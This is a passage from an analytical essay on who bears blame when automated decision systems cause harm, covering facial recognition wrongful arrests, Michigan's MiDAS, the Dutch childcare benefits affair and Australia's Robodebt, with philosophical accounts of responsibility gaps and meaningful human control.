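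According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's own policy allowed police to use a match only as a lead, not to establish identity. Such a policy can leave a detective more exposed to blame than no policy would, because the claimant can use it as evidence that the detective knew better, and the city can point out that it had told its officers what to do.

A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities goes further in protecting employers. Under it, a proven violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges" (KLC, 2025). The wording appears designed to stop people from using a breach of the policy in a civil lawsuit. If a city adopted it, officers could lose their jobs for ignoring the "lead only" rule, while the person they arrested could get no compensation for the breach itself. That person could still claim that the arrest violated the constitution, because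 a local policy cannot bar such a claim.

### Where the blame went

In June 2026 the ACLU brought another suit, on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested for a crime in a Florida city he says he had never been to. A facial recognition system had scored him as a 93 per cent match to a grainy image. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026) lists the defendants as a city and two county sheriffs. The table compares the five cases.

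| Case | Blamed in public | Disciplined | Sued | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Investigators, by the chief; detective and city, by his lawyers | Nobody, under the public settlement terms | Detective, city and chief | City paid |
| Woodruff | Investigators, by the chief | Nobody, in the court's account | Detective and city | None awarded against the detective |
| Lipps | Detectives' errors and poor training, by the chief | Possibly nobody, according to the chief | Detective and city | Undecided |
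| Osorio | Detective, in the lawsuit | No discipline reported | Detective | Undecided |
| Dillon | Police, by the ACLU | No discipline reported | City and two sheriffs | Undecided |

The public statements fit Green's premise well. Police chiefs in Detroit and Fargo attributed the error to the investigation, and four of the five suits name the detective. The table lists no software vendor as a defendant. The "lead only" rule helps explain this, because a vendor that has told police not to trust a match can say the police misused its product.

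Cities have faced consequences over these arrests, but none of the cases shows a police chief personally paying damages or losing a job over the decision to use the technology. Detroit paid Williams, accepted court-enforceable rules and had to re-examine years of arrests. Fargo faces a $10 million claim. These burdens fall on the cities and, through them, on taxpayers.

Others have blamed the detectives in public, but the detectives have not suffered the consequences that the premise would suggest either. No detective in the table is known to have paid damages, and the one whose case has reached judgment won. Still, being a defendant for two years is unpleasant, and discipline can happen out of public view.

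There is also a strong case that the detectives deserved much of the blame. The clerk in the invented benefits agency had 15 minutes for each flag and could not see the wage records. Police had more than a year between the theft at Shinola and Williams's arrest. They arrested Dillon eight months after the match, according to Waagmeester (2026) in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*. A phone call, a visit or a request for bank records might have cleared each of these suspects. Such enquiries are a detective's ordinary job, and a detective can check whether a woman in Tennessee was in North Dakota on the day of a fraud without understanding how the software works.

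The allegations about warrants are more serious still, because magistrates depend on detectives for their information. If Williams and Osorio are right about what the detectives left out, the detectives failed to check the facial recognition matches properly and also prevented the magistrates from catching the error.

The best defence of the detectives is that their departments made these mistakes easy. Williams's lawyers themselves alleged that Detroit had neither a policy on facial recognition nor training in it. Oliver received a name that three colleagues in a specialist unit had already agreed on, and the victim then confidently identified the same person, so it was not absurd for Oliver to think she had enough evidence for a warrant. Detroit's leaders had a warning that she may not have had, because Williams's lawsuit had been pending for almost two years when police arrested Woodruff.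 The leaders still allowed detectives to support a warrant with a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

The detectives are still partly to blame. One wrongful arrest can be explained by a careless detective, but repeated wrongful arrests by the same method are better evidence against whoever permitted it. Detroit's audit could show how far this applies across the department, because auditors must record whether independent evidence supported each arrest. If only a few detectives made the unsupported arrests, they probably ignored what their colleagues understood. The people who wrote the department's rules and training bear more of the blame if such arrests are spread across the department.

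## Benefit systems and the problem of many hands

A benefits agency can repeat one mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone stops it. A few careless clerks can't explain errors on that scale, so attention turns to the people who designed the system and wrote its rules, and there are usually many of them. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used "the problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of holding any official morally responsible for a government decision when so many officials contribute to it in so many ways.

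### When nobody answers and when the wrong person does

Suppose legislators ask the invented benefits agency why the warehouse worker lost her money, and the engineers, the director and the clerk each reply that they did what was expected of them. If the legislators give up at that point, the result is diffusion, because several people helped cause the harm and none answers for it. If the director instead sacks the clerk, the wrong person answers for the harm, which is displacement. A moral crumple zone is a form of displacement.

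When responsibility is diffused, several people may each deserve some of the blame, but outsiders can't tell how much. To them, it looks much like a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame. An investigator with access to the files may be able to work out each person's share.

People usually respond to the problem by holding either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The first could mean blaming a minister for something officials had hidden, and the second would mean treating a clerk who objected the same as a director who ignored the objection.

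Thompson prefers to judge each official personally, using a causal criterion and a volitional one. Roughly, the first is whether the official's conduct contributed to the result, and the second is whether the official acted knowingly and freely. Officials who say "somebody else would have signed it" are denying that they made any difference, and those who say "nobody told me" are denying that they knew. Both excuses are claims about what happened, so an inquiry can check them against emails and meeting notes.

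### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan adopted its Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, after a severe recession. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and in 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software could decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could in itself be a good thing because computers are more consistent, but he complained that the agency had cast "too big a net".

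Many of the false findings came from averaging. The agency had wage figures for a whole quarter, but a claimant's right to benefits depended on when they had worked. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job. Averaging would assign $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so the claimant would seem to be hiding wages in the eight weeks when they truthfully reported none.

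The accused often had little chance to explain. A class action filed in 2015 alleged that the software sent questions to online accounts and then ruled against people who had never seen them (Associated Press, 2017).

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed decisions that the computer had made alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong. It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final reversal rate for these cases was 44 per cent.

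This doesn't show that staff had caught half of the computer's errors, because the two groups of cases may have differed. The agency also described the second group only as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a mouse click to a proper investigation.

The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the overall rate:

| Reason for reversal | Share | Approximate number of cases |
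|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| Contact with the claimant produced new information | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 |
| A tribunal had sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

Staff could probably have prevented some of these errors. In the second group, a phone call might have produced the new information. In the fourth, a careful check should have shown that there was no overpayment, which a fraud finding requires. But nearly three quarters of the reversals came from averaging, a practice the agency had used to establish fraud and the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A caseworker could have avoided these errors only by getting a weekly breakdown from the employer, and the agency admitted that employers were often hard to persuade. Whoever approved the averaging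 had far more control over these errors than the staff who applied it.

The word "wrong" is also imprecise for the averaged cases. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the claimants may have concealed wages, but the evidence against them was too weak to support a finding of fraud.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. In January 2017 a federal judge barred it from collecting the disputed debts until staff had reviewed and affirmed each finding. Wanda Stokes, the director of its parent agency, announced a review of the leadership and hired a new senior deputy director from Utah. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement, and some also sued the system's vendors.

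Stokes's announcement sorted the errors by cause but did not name the officials who had approved the averaging. It did not blame the caseworkers either, although staff had taken part in more than half of the disputed decisions. Responsibility was mostly diffused, because the agency as an institution, rather than the individuals behind the method, answered for the harm.

Problems continued after staff took over the decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency closed 99.9 per cent of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review between January 2020 and December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. But state auditors found that it had made no payments related to nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 fraud investigations still open. Claimants in those cases cannot appeal or hold a reviewer responsible for a wrong decision, because no decision has been made.

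### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials did review flagged files, but they had very little information. Parents there pay for private daycare and claim the cost back from the tax authority. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a "risk classification model" to score the risk that an application was inaccurate. The model was self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying the change. Applications with high scores went to an official for manual review. The official knew that the score was high but was not told why.

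The model included the category "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Amnesty research reported by DutchNews.nl (2021). An official who doesn't know that a parent's nationality raised the score can't discount it, and may search the file for another fault to explain the warning.

A risk of inaccuracy also does not imply fraud, because a parent may have miscounted the hours of care. But the authorities penalised families "over a mere suspicion of fraud", according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022).

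The law limited officials' discretion even more than the software did. Until 2019, the tax authority treated entitlement as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court supported this reading. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. A diligent official who noticed the missing €200 would therefore have made her position worse. Managers also had staff investigate whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, so the model did not select all of the victims. Better review of the model's scores would not have changed these policies.

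According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, tens of thousands of parents, most of them from immigrant backgrounds, had to repay large sums, sometimes in six figures. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing the law and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of it. The government resigned the following month.

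Officials had reviewed files by hand, but the cabinet took the blame rather than the caseworkers. Its collective resignation did little to establish which minister or manager knew what, and Mark Rutte, prime minister since 2010, went on to lead the next government. Much of the personal responsibility therefore remained diffuse.

In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

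### Income averaging in Australia

Australia made the same arithmetic mistake as Michigan and deliberately removed most of the people who might have caught it. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran the scheme now known as Robodebt to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then studies without income for the other 16 fortnights of the year. She claims a benefit only while studying. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit, so she owes nothing.

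Suppose her employer reports the $13,000 to the tax office as income for the whole year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight, or $200 above the limit. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $100 in each of the 16 fortnights when she received support because she had no wages. The department would demand $1,600, or $1,760 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty.

Averaging is harmless if a person's income is steady and other evidence confirms it, and the department had occasionally used it that way before. But its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. This figure comes from an official summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

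According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), when a person's tax records and declared income didn't match, a compliance officer used to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to provide more specific pay details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. Robodebt began with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and the department hoped to process most of them online with few staff or none.

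The person accused of owing money now had to do the checking. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The software sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, the fault that cost the hypothetical warehouse worker her benefit.

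Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", used only if the recipient had not taken the chance to provide better information. This resembles citing a reviewer's signature to defend a decision. The department could treat the recipient's silence as the reason for the mistake, even though about 60 per cent of people in its 2015 pilot had not responded to its attempts to contact them. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online scheme.

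### What happened to the objections of Robodebt's staff

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was one of the staff who realised early that the process did not gather enough information to investigate a mismatch properly. She raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later with her director.

On 25 January 2017 Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The same day, Campbell assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that this was false and that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor later met senior officials, who told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, according to The Canberra Times.

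Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, notes that other public servants told the Commission they had felt silenced, and that some had left the public service. Taylor did not suffer from automation bias and was competent to recognise a bad method, but she had no authority over it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and give managers a proper process for responding to staff feedback.

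In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, put people back into part of the process by introducing a manual step that staff had to take before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The Commission accepted that he partly wanted to make the system work better, but found that he was also trying to repair the scheme's public image and avoid open scrutiny of its fundamental features.

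Most debates about human review lack this kind of evidence of motive, which comes from an inquiry that could read internal documents and question the minister. The finding supports part of the accusation of humanwashing. However, Tudge's motives were mixed, and the finding concerns a change to an existing scheme, so it is weak evidence of why other agencies add reviewers.

The manual step did not fix the underlying fault. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated. Staff could follow the new procedure perfectly and still send the student a demand for $1,760.

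### Whom the Royal Commission held responsible

The government stopped basing debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. A new government, elected in May 2022, set up the Royal Commission that August. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

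These allowed her to trace the decision from one official to the next. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. By March that warning no longer appeared. The version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

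In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt. Social Services officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers and departments later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026:

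| Person and position | Royal Commission's finding, 2023 | Corrupt conduct, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet | Yes |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Acted to mislead the Ombudsman | Yes |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Acted to mislead the Ombudsman | No |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Failed to give frank advice about the scheme's legal weakness | No |
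| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No |

Holmes came close to the approach Thompson recommends by asking what each person had done and what they had known. She criticised several other ministers, but concluded that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, had been entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. She also could not conclude that two less senior officials involved in removing the reference to averaging had meant to mislead Cabinet.

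The two sets of findings can differ without contradicting each other. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers particular events and applies a statutory definition of corrupt conduct. A minister who fails to ask an obvious question may be doing the job badly without being corrupt. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knowingly stayed silent, so the difference is harder to accept in Campbell's case.

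Nobody has been prosecuted because of these referrals. The anti-corruption commission found too little admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made during its investigation. An inquiry that can compel officials to answer questions is good at resolving the problem of many hands, but prosecutors may be unable to use those answers. ACOSS (2026), the national council for community services, said the outcome would be devastating for victims.

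SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a separate inquiry by the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that kept staff from raising problems properly. Holmes had referred only current employees to the regulator because only they could be sanctioned, which meant that officials could avoid discipline by leaving. She recommended changing the law so that the regulator could also make disciplinary declarations against former staff and agency heads.

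The government has paid far more than any individual. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government, and so to taxpayers, at more than $2.4 billion.

### What carried the blame past the frontline

Robodebt's outcome probably owed something to the fact that ministers could not blame a human reviewer, especially in the early years, when a computer had raised most of the debts. But the other two cases suggest that this was not decisive. Dutch officials had reviewed flagged files, and the blame still reached the cabinet. In Michigan, the agency did not publicly trace the averaging to particular officials, even though the computer had made more than 20,000 findings on its own.

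Scale seems to matter more. When police arrest an innocent person, a chief can plausibly blame the detective who requested the warrant, but no minister could plausibly blame a caseworker for debts that the government had to refund to 381,000 people. When there are many victims, they can also come together and find lawyers, journalists and politicians willing to take up the matter.

Even so, scale only creates pressure to investigate. It took powerful inquiries to expose what ministers and senior officials had done in Australia and the Netherlands, and Australia held its inquiry only after voters had replaced the government responsible. Michigan's audits, court cases and huge review of old decisions were good at finding and correcting wrong decisions, but they did not require anyone to explain in public who had known that averaging was unreliable.

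Frontline staff did not take most of the blame in any of the three cases, which counts against Green's last premise. But the cases are not a fair sample, since they became famous because the harm was enormous and somebody investigated it. If a reviewer signs one bad decision and the claimant gives up, there will be no Royal Commission, and a manager can discipline the reviewer without anyone outside noticing. Blame may shift to frontline staff more often in small cases, where it is also hardest to detect.

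The claim that leaders escape consequences holds up better if it refers to personal punishment. But they escaped punishment because resignations were collective, officials had left their posts, or admissions were inadmissible in court, and a reviewer's signature had little to do with it.

All three affairs increased the demand for human involvement. Michigan gave fraud decisions to trained staff, and in its *Government Response* to the Royal Commission, the Australian government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". After the Dutch affair, Politico quoted a call for a person to handle every government decision based on AI, although officials had already been reviewing the model's flags. If agencies carry out these promises without giving staff the records, time and authority they need to reject a bad method, caseworkers will end up signing off on the next mistake.

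## Is a person who rubber-stamps morally responsible?

Caseworkers who sign off on an agency's mistake help cause the harm, but they may not deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person had enough say over what happened, and the knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Andreas Matthias combines the two in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argues that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding an action and can choose freely from a suitable set of alternatives.

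Failing to meet a condition for moral responsibility is no excuse if the failure is the person's own fault. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain "tracing", in which responsibility for the crash goes back to an earlier choice that the driver controlled.

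### One wrong flag, four clerks

Suppose four benefits offices receive the same wrong flag. The system counted the warehouse worker's job twice because her employer changed its name. In each office, a clerk confirms the flag and the worker loses her benefit. As before, a proper check takes 40 minutes and three quarters of all flags are wrong.

- The *powerless clerk* has an hour for the file, reads the wage records and finds the mistake. But the screen offers only a "confirm" button, and there is no other way to close the case.
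- The *uninformed clerk* can cancel flags and has an hour and the records. Managers have said that the software never makes mistakes about employment, so the clerk checks only the name and address on the letter.
- The *hurried clerk* can cancel flags and knows how often they are wrong, but has ninety seconds for each.
- The *careless clerk* can cancel flags, knows how often they are wrong, and has an hour and the records, but confirms the flag without opening them.

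The powerless clerk knows more about the case than anyone else in the agency but cannot change the result. The uninformed clerk could have cancelled the flag but saw no reason to. Ignorance is a good excuse only if it was reasonable. It would be a poor one if the clerk had skipped a training session on employers' names, or if claimants had been phoning for weeks to complain about the same mistake.

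The hurried clerk is harder to judge. At ninety seconds each, the clerk gets through 280 files in a seven-hour day, and about 210 of them concern honest people. Spending 40 minutes on the warehouse worker's file would have saved her, but it would have taken the time for about 27 files, and nothing on the screen singled hers out. It seems unfair to blame the clerk for missing this particular mistake. But the clerk knew that any given flag was probably wrong. Lack of time explains why the clerk didn't check the flag, but not why the clerk confirmed it instead of cancelling it.

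The careless clerk meets both conditions but might plead automation bias. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 study of a simulated fire in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had already malfunctioned and a safe route was clearly marked. When everyone makes the same mistake, it is hard to call any one of them careless. But people in a fire have to decide quickly, and this clerk had an hour. The excuse is stronger if colleagues with the same hour also leave the records unopened.

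A review can fail for reasons that excuse the reviewer or for reasons that don't. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and share the aims of the oversight. Clerks who lack understanding or power are excused. Careless clerks lack self-control or don't share the aims, and people normally blame each other for those failings.

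### The argument for excusing the clerk

The argument that a rubber-stamping clerk is blameless has three premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. A clerk whose agency withholds authority, information or time lacks that control or knowledge.
3. The clerk is not at fault for lacking it.

If all three are true, the clerk does not deserve blame for the harm. The argument works for the powerless clerk and, if the ignorance was reasonable, for the uninformed one. It fails for the careless clerk because the agency withheld nothing. Whether it works for the hurried clerk depends on how much control a person needs to deserve blame.

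*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* adds a fairness argument based on the "public service bargain", in which officials accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An agency breaks this bargain if it makes clerks follow a system's output and then blames them for the result. The paper also argues that it is illegitimate to credit or blame people for outputs they cannot verify, which would protect the hurried clerk from blame as well.

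The bargain is a good reason for the agency not to punish its clerks, but a weaker answer to the warehouse worker, who never agreed to it and may reasonably expect an official to care whether a demand is correct.

### Signing, reporting and refusing

Even a clerk who could not have prevented the loss may be to blame for signing. Suppose the letter states that a staff member has reviewed the worker's case. Both the hurried clerk and the careless one know this is false, and a lack of time to check a file does not force anyone to say they have checked it.

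The best reply is that the clerk did not write the letter. Everyone in the office may understand "confirm" to mean "processed", and the director approved wording that claimants will understand differently. The director therefore bears much of the blame for the deception. But a clerk who has seen the letter knows how claimants will read it, so the clerk is still partly to blame.

By signing, a person also seems to accept responsibility for whatever follows. Matthias similarly says that people who operate a machine as the manufacturer specifies signal that they accept responsibility for the consequences. He thinks this is fair because the manual describes what the machine will do. The uninformed clerk in effect had a false manual, so the signature is weaker grounds for holding the clerk responsible.

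Another objection is that clerks can do more than confirm or cancel, since they can also report a fault, slow down or refuse to take part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked this but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if the system by then left no way to avoid it. They also expect designers to make such checks possible, so a clerk whose agency hides how the software works has a defence.

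How much a clerk must do depends on how much effort or risk it would take and what it would achieve. Reporting the double-counted job takes one email, so even a powerless clerk deserves some blame for not sending it. But reporting a problem may achieve nothing, as Colleen Taylor found when she raised her concerns about Robodebt.

Slowing down is harder. If the hurried clerk spent 40 minutes on each file, they would finish about ten a day instead of 280, and a manager would soon notice. Slowing down might not help claimants either. It protects honest people if the agency keeps paying them until a flag is reviewed, but if the agency stops payments first, they wait longer for their money.

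A clerk who refuses altogether could be fired, and a colleague would probably sign the file an hour later. That the colleague would sign does not excuse the clerk for signing, but it does affect how much the clerk should have to sacrifice by refusing. Few people would expect a clerk to lose a salary to delay a wrong demand by an hour. They might expect it if the file would send a child back to a violent home and a refusal would force a senior official to look again.

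Real cases often mix good and bad excuses. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, when a conventional alarm sent a monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee there, working unsupervised on his third day, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. Chiodo and colleagues blame poor training and support, but also list "lacking courage". Blaming a beginner for a guard who got lost would be harsher than saying he should have rung the brigade, though he may have feared the consequences of a false callout.

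Critics of leniency also worry that excusing officials will make them careless. If "I had no time" is always accepted as an excuse, clerks have less reason to use the time they do have. *A Moral Agency Framework* gives this worry some support by arguing that bureaucracies depend on people who respond to the prospect of punishment.

However, punishment can improve a clerk's behaviour only if the clerk can act differently. Punishing the powerless clerk would teach colleagues not to admit finding mistakes. An agency can excuse that clerk and still punish the careless one if it asks what each could have done. Excusing clerks who had no time for review also gives leaders a reason to provide that time, because they can no longer answer a complaint by blaming a clerk.

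### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a clerk has a good excuse, everyone else may have one too. Matthias argued that learning machines would make this more common. Normally, he writes, people hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer responsible when it does not. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own behaviour in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, so Matthias sees a responsibility gap.

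He also considers having a person verify the machine's output, but dismisses this in a footnote as a "trivial solution". The machine looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist, and he argues that nobody would need it if an expert could check every diagnosis. Elsewhere he says that human supervision is increasingly impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons.

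This argument is strong for the cancer software but weak for benefits. The invented agency's software flags 2,800 claims a month, and 14 clerks could spend 40 minutes checking each one. Checking all 100,000 claims that carefully would take more than 470 clerks, so the software would save a great deal of work even if clerks properly checked every flag. The agency has only five clerks because its leaders have not hired nine more. If supervision is impossible only because they chose not to pay for it, they are responsible for that choice.

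Matthias's argument applies only to machines that learn. The income averaging in Michigan and Australia was a fixed rule that officials could have understood before they used it. The Dutch risk model did learn, but people still decided to use it and to keep the reasons for its results from the officials who reviewed the files.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* takes the first view. It rejects the assumption that there is a gap, which is shared by pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap.

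*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues instead that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. This is easiest to accept when every option is terrible, because it may be a relief if no one has to bear the guilt of choosing. The warehouse worker's case involved no such choice, since one phone call would have shown that she was honest.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. His argument depends on a sense of responsibility in which people are "morally answerable" for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an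 explanation and an acknowledgement of his part.

On Kiener's view, clerks can be excused for what happened and still owe an answer. All four clerks owe the warehouse worker one because reviewers have an obligation to guard against wrong flags, and the engineers and the director owe one too. The powerless clerk could simply say, "I found the mistake and had no way to stop it," which would also tell the worker whom to ask next.

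It does not fully answer Matthias, though, because many people may owe explanations without any of them deserving blame. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this faultless kind of answerability as real moral responsibility, and he offers it as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's, not as a proof.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent gaps from opening in the first place. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more broadly. Being "in the loop" is not enough for control, they argue, because a person's task may be merely to press a button when a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control":

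- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons that people have and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

They illustrate tracking with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The fraud software similarly detects changes of name when it should detect undeclared jobs. One can test for tracking by asking whether different facts would have changed the result. In all four benefits offices, the warehouse worker loses her money whether she is honest or not. The test, which treats the clerks and the software as one system, therefore shows that adding the clerks made no difference to her.

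A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. They consider the weapon under control and the commander culpable. If the benefits director wanted to recover money and did not care who was honest, a clerk with ninety seconds per file is delivering the results the director wanted.

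The tracing condition is most useful for the case of the uninformed clerk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a gap in responsibility can open when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, the engineers may know that the software matches employers by name but assume that clerks will catch the errors, while the clerk accepts responsibility without knowing about the problem, so nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible for it.

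Someone else may still be to blame. Whoever decided what to tell the clerks is responsible for their ignorance if that person knew about the problem or could easily have found out.

None of these writers discusses the four clerks, but their accounts suggest the following.

| Clerk | Matthias | Kiener | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless | Not responsible, for lack of control | Owes an explanation of why the mistake stood | The clerk's reasons cannot change the result |
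| Uninformed | Not responsible, for lack of knowledge | Owes an explanation of what managers said | Responsibility must trace to someone who understood the software |
| Hurried | Probably not responsible, for lack of real control | Owes an explanation of the ninety seconds | The clerk has no time to notice a reason to cancel |
| Careless | Responsible | Owes an explanation but has no excuse | Responsibility traces to the clerk |

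An agency could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training the hurried clerk thoroughly, since the clerk would then understand the software and a reviewer's duties. But the review would still fail the tracking condition, because the training would not change the results.

Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish three arrangements by how much control they give a person. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the system's result stand or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the system hands over to a person who makes one choice that shapes the result. In an "involved interaction", the person and the system pass the work back and forth. The uninformed, hurried and careless clerks all have trivial monitoring jobs, and the powerless clerk has even less control because they cannot stop anything. A clerk who could merge the two employers' names and have the software recalculate the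 score would have more control than any of them.

However, more involvement makes it harder to work out who contributed what. The Polish counsellors chose many of the answers that their software used, so a wrong profile could come from a counsellor's choice, the scoring or both. This is a problem of evidence, and a counsellor who knowingly ticked a misleading answer is still responsible for doing so even if nobody can reconstruct its effect on the score.

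### Is there only so much responsibility to go round?

The blame the clerk deserves need not reduce the blame the director deserves, because a harm does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility. People often talk as if it did when they describe "sharing" responsibility or "shifting" it to someone else.

But suppose officials in two departments, unaware of each other, sign orders to stop the same payment on the same morning, and either order would have been enough. It makes more sense to hold each official fully responsible for stopping the payment than to divide a fixed sum of responsibility between them. Dividing it would make each only half as responsible as if they had acted alone, just because someone they didn't know about also signed an order.

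The benefits case is different because neither the flag nor the signature would have been enough alone. Some philosophers would say that the director and the clerk are each only partly responsible, since each made only part of the difference. Others would say that both can be fully responsible. On either view, the director's responsibility depends on what the director did and knew, not on whether the clerk also deserves blame. If a timer replaced the clerk and automatically confirmed every flag, the director would have nobody to share the blame with, but the choice of threshold would be no worse.

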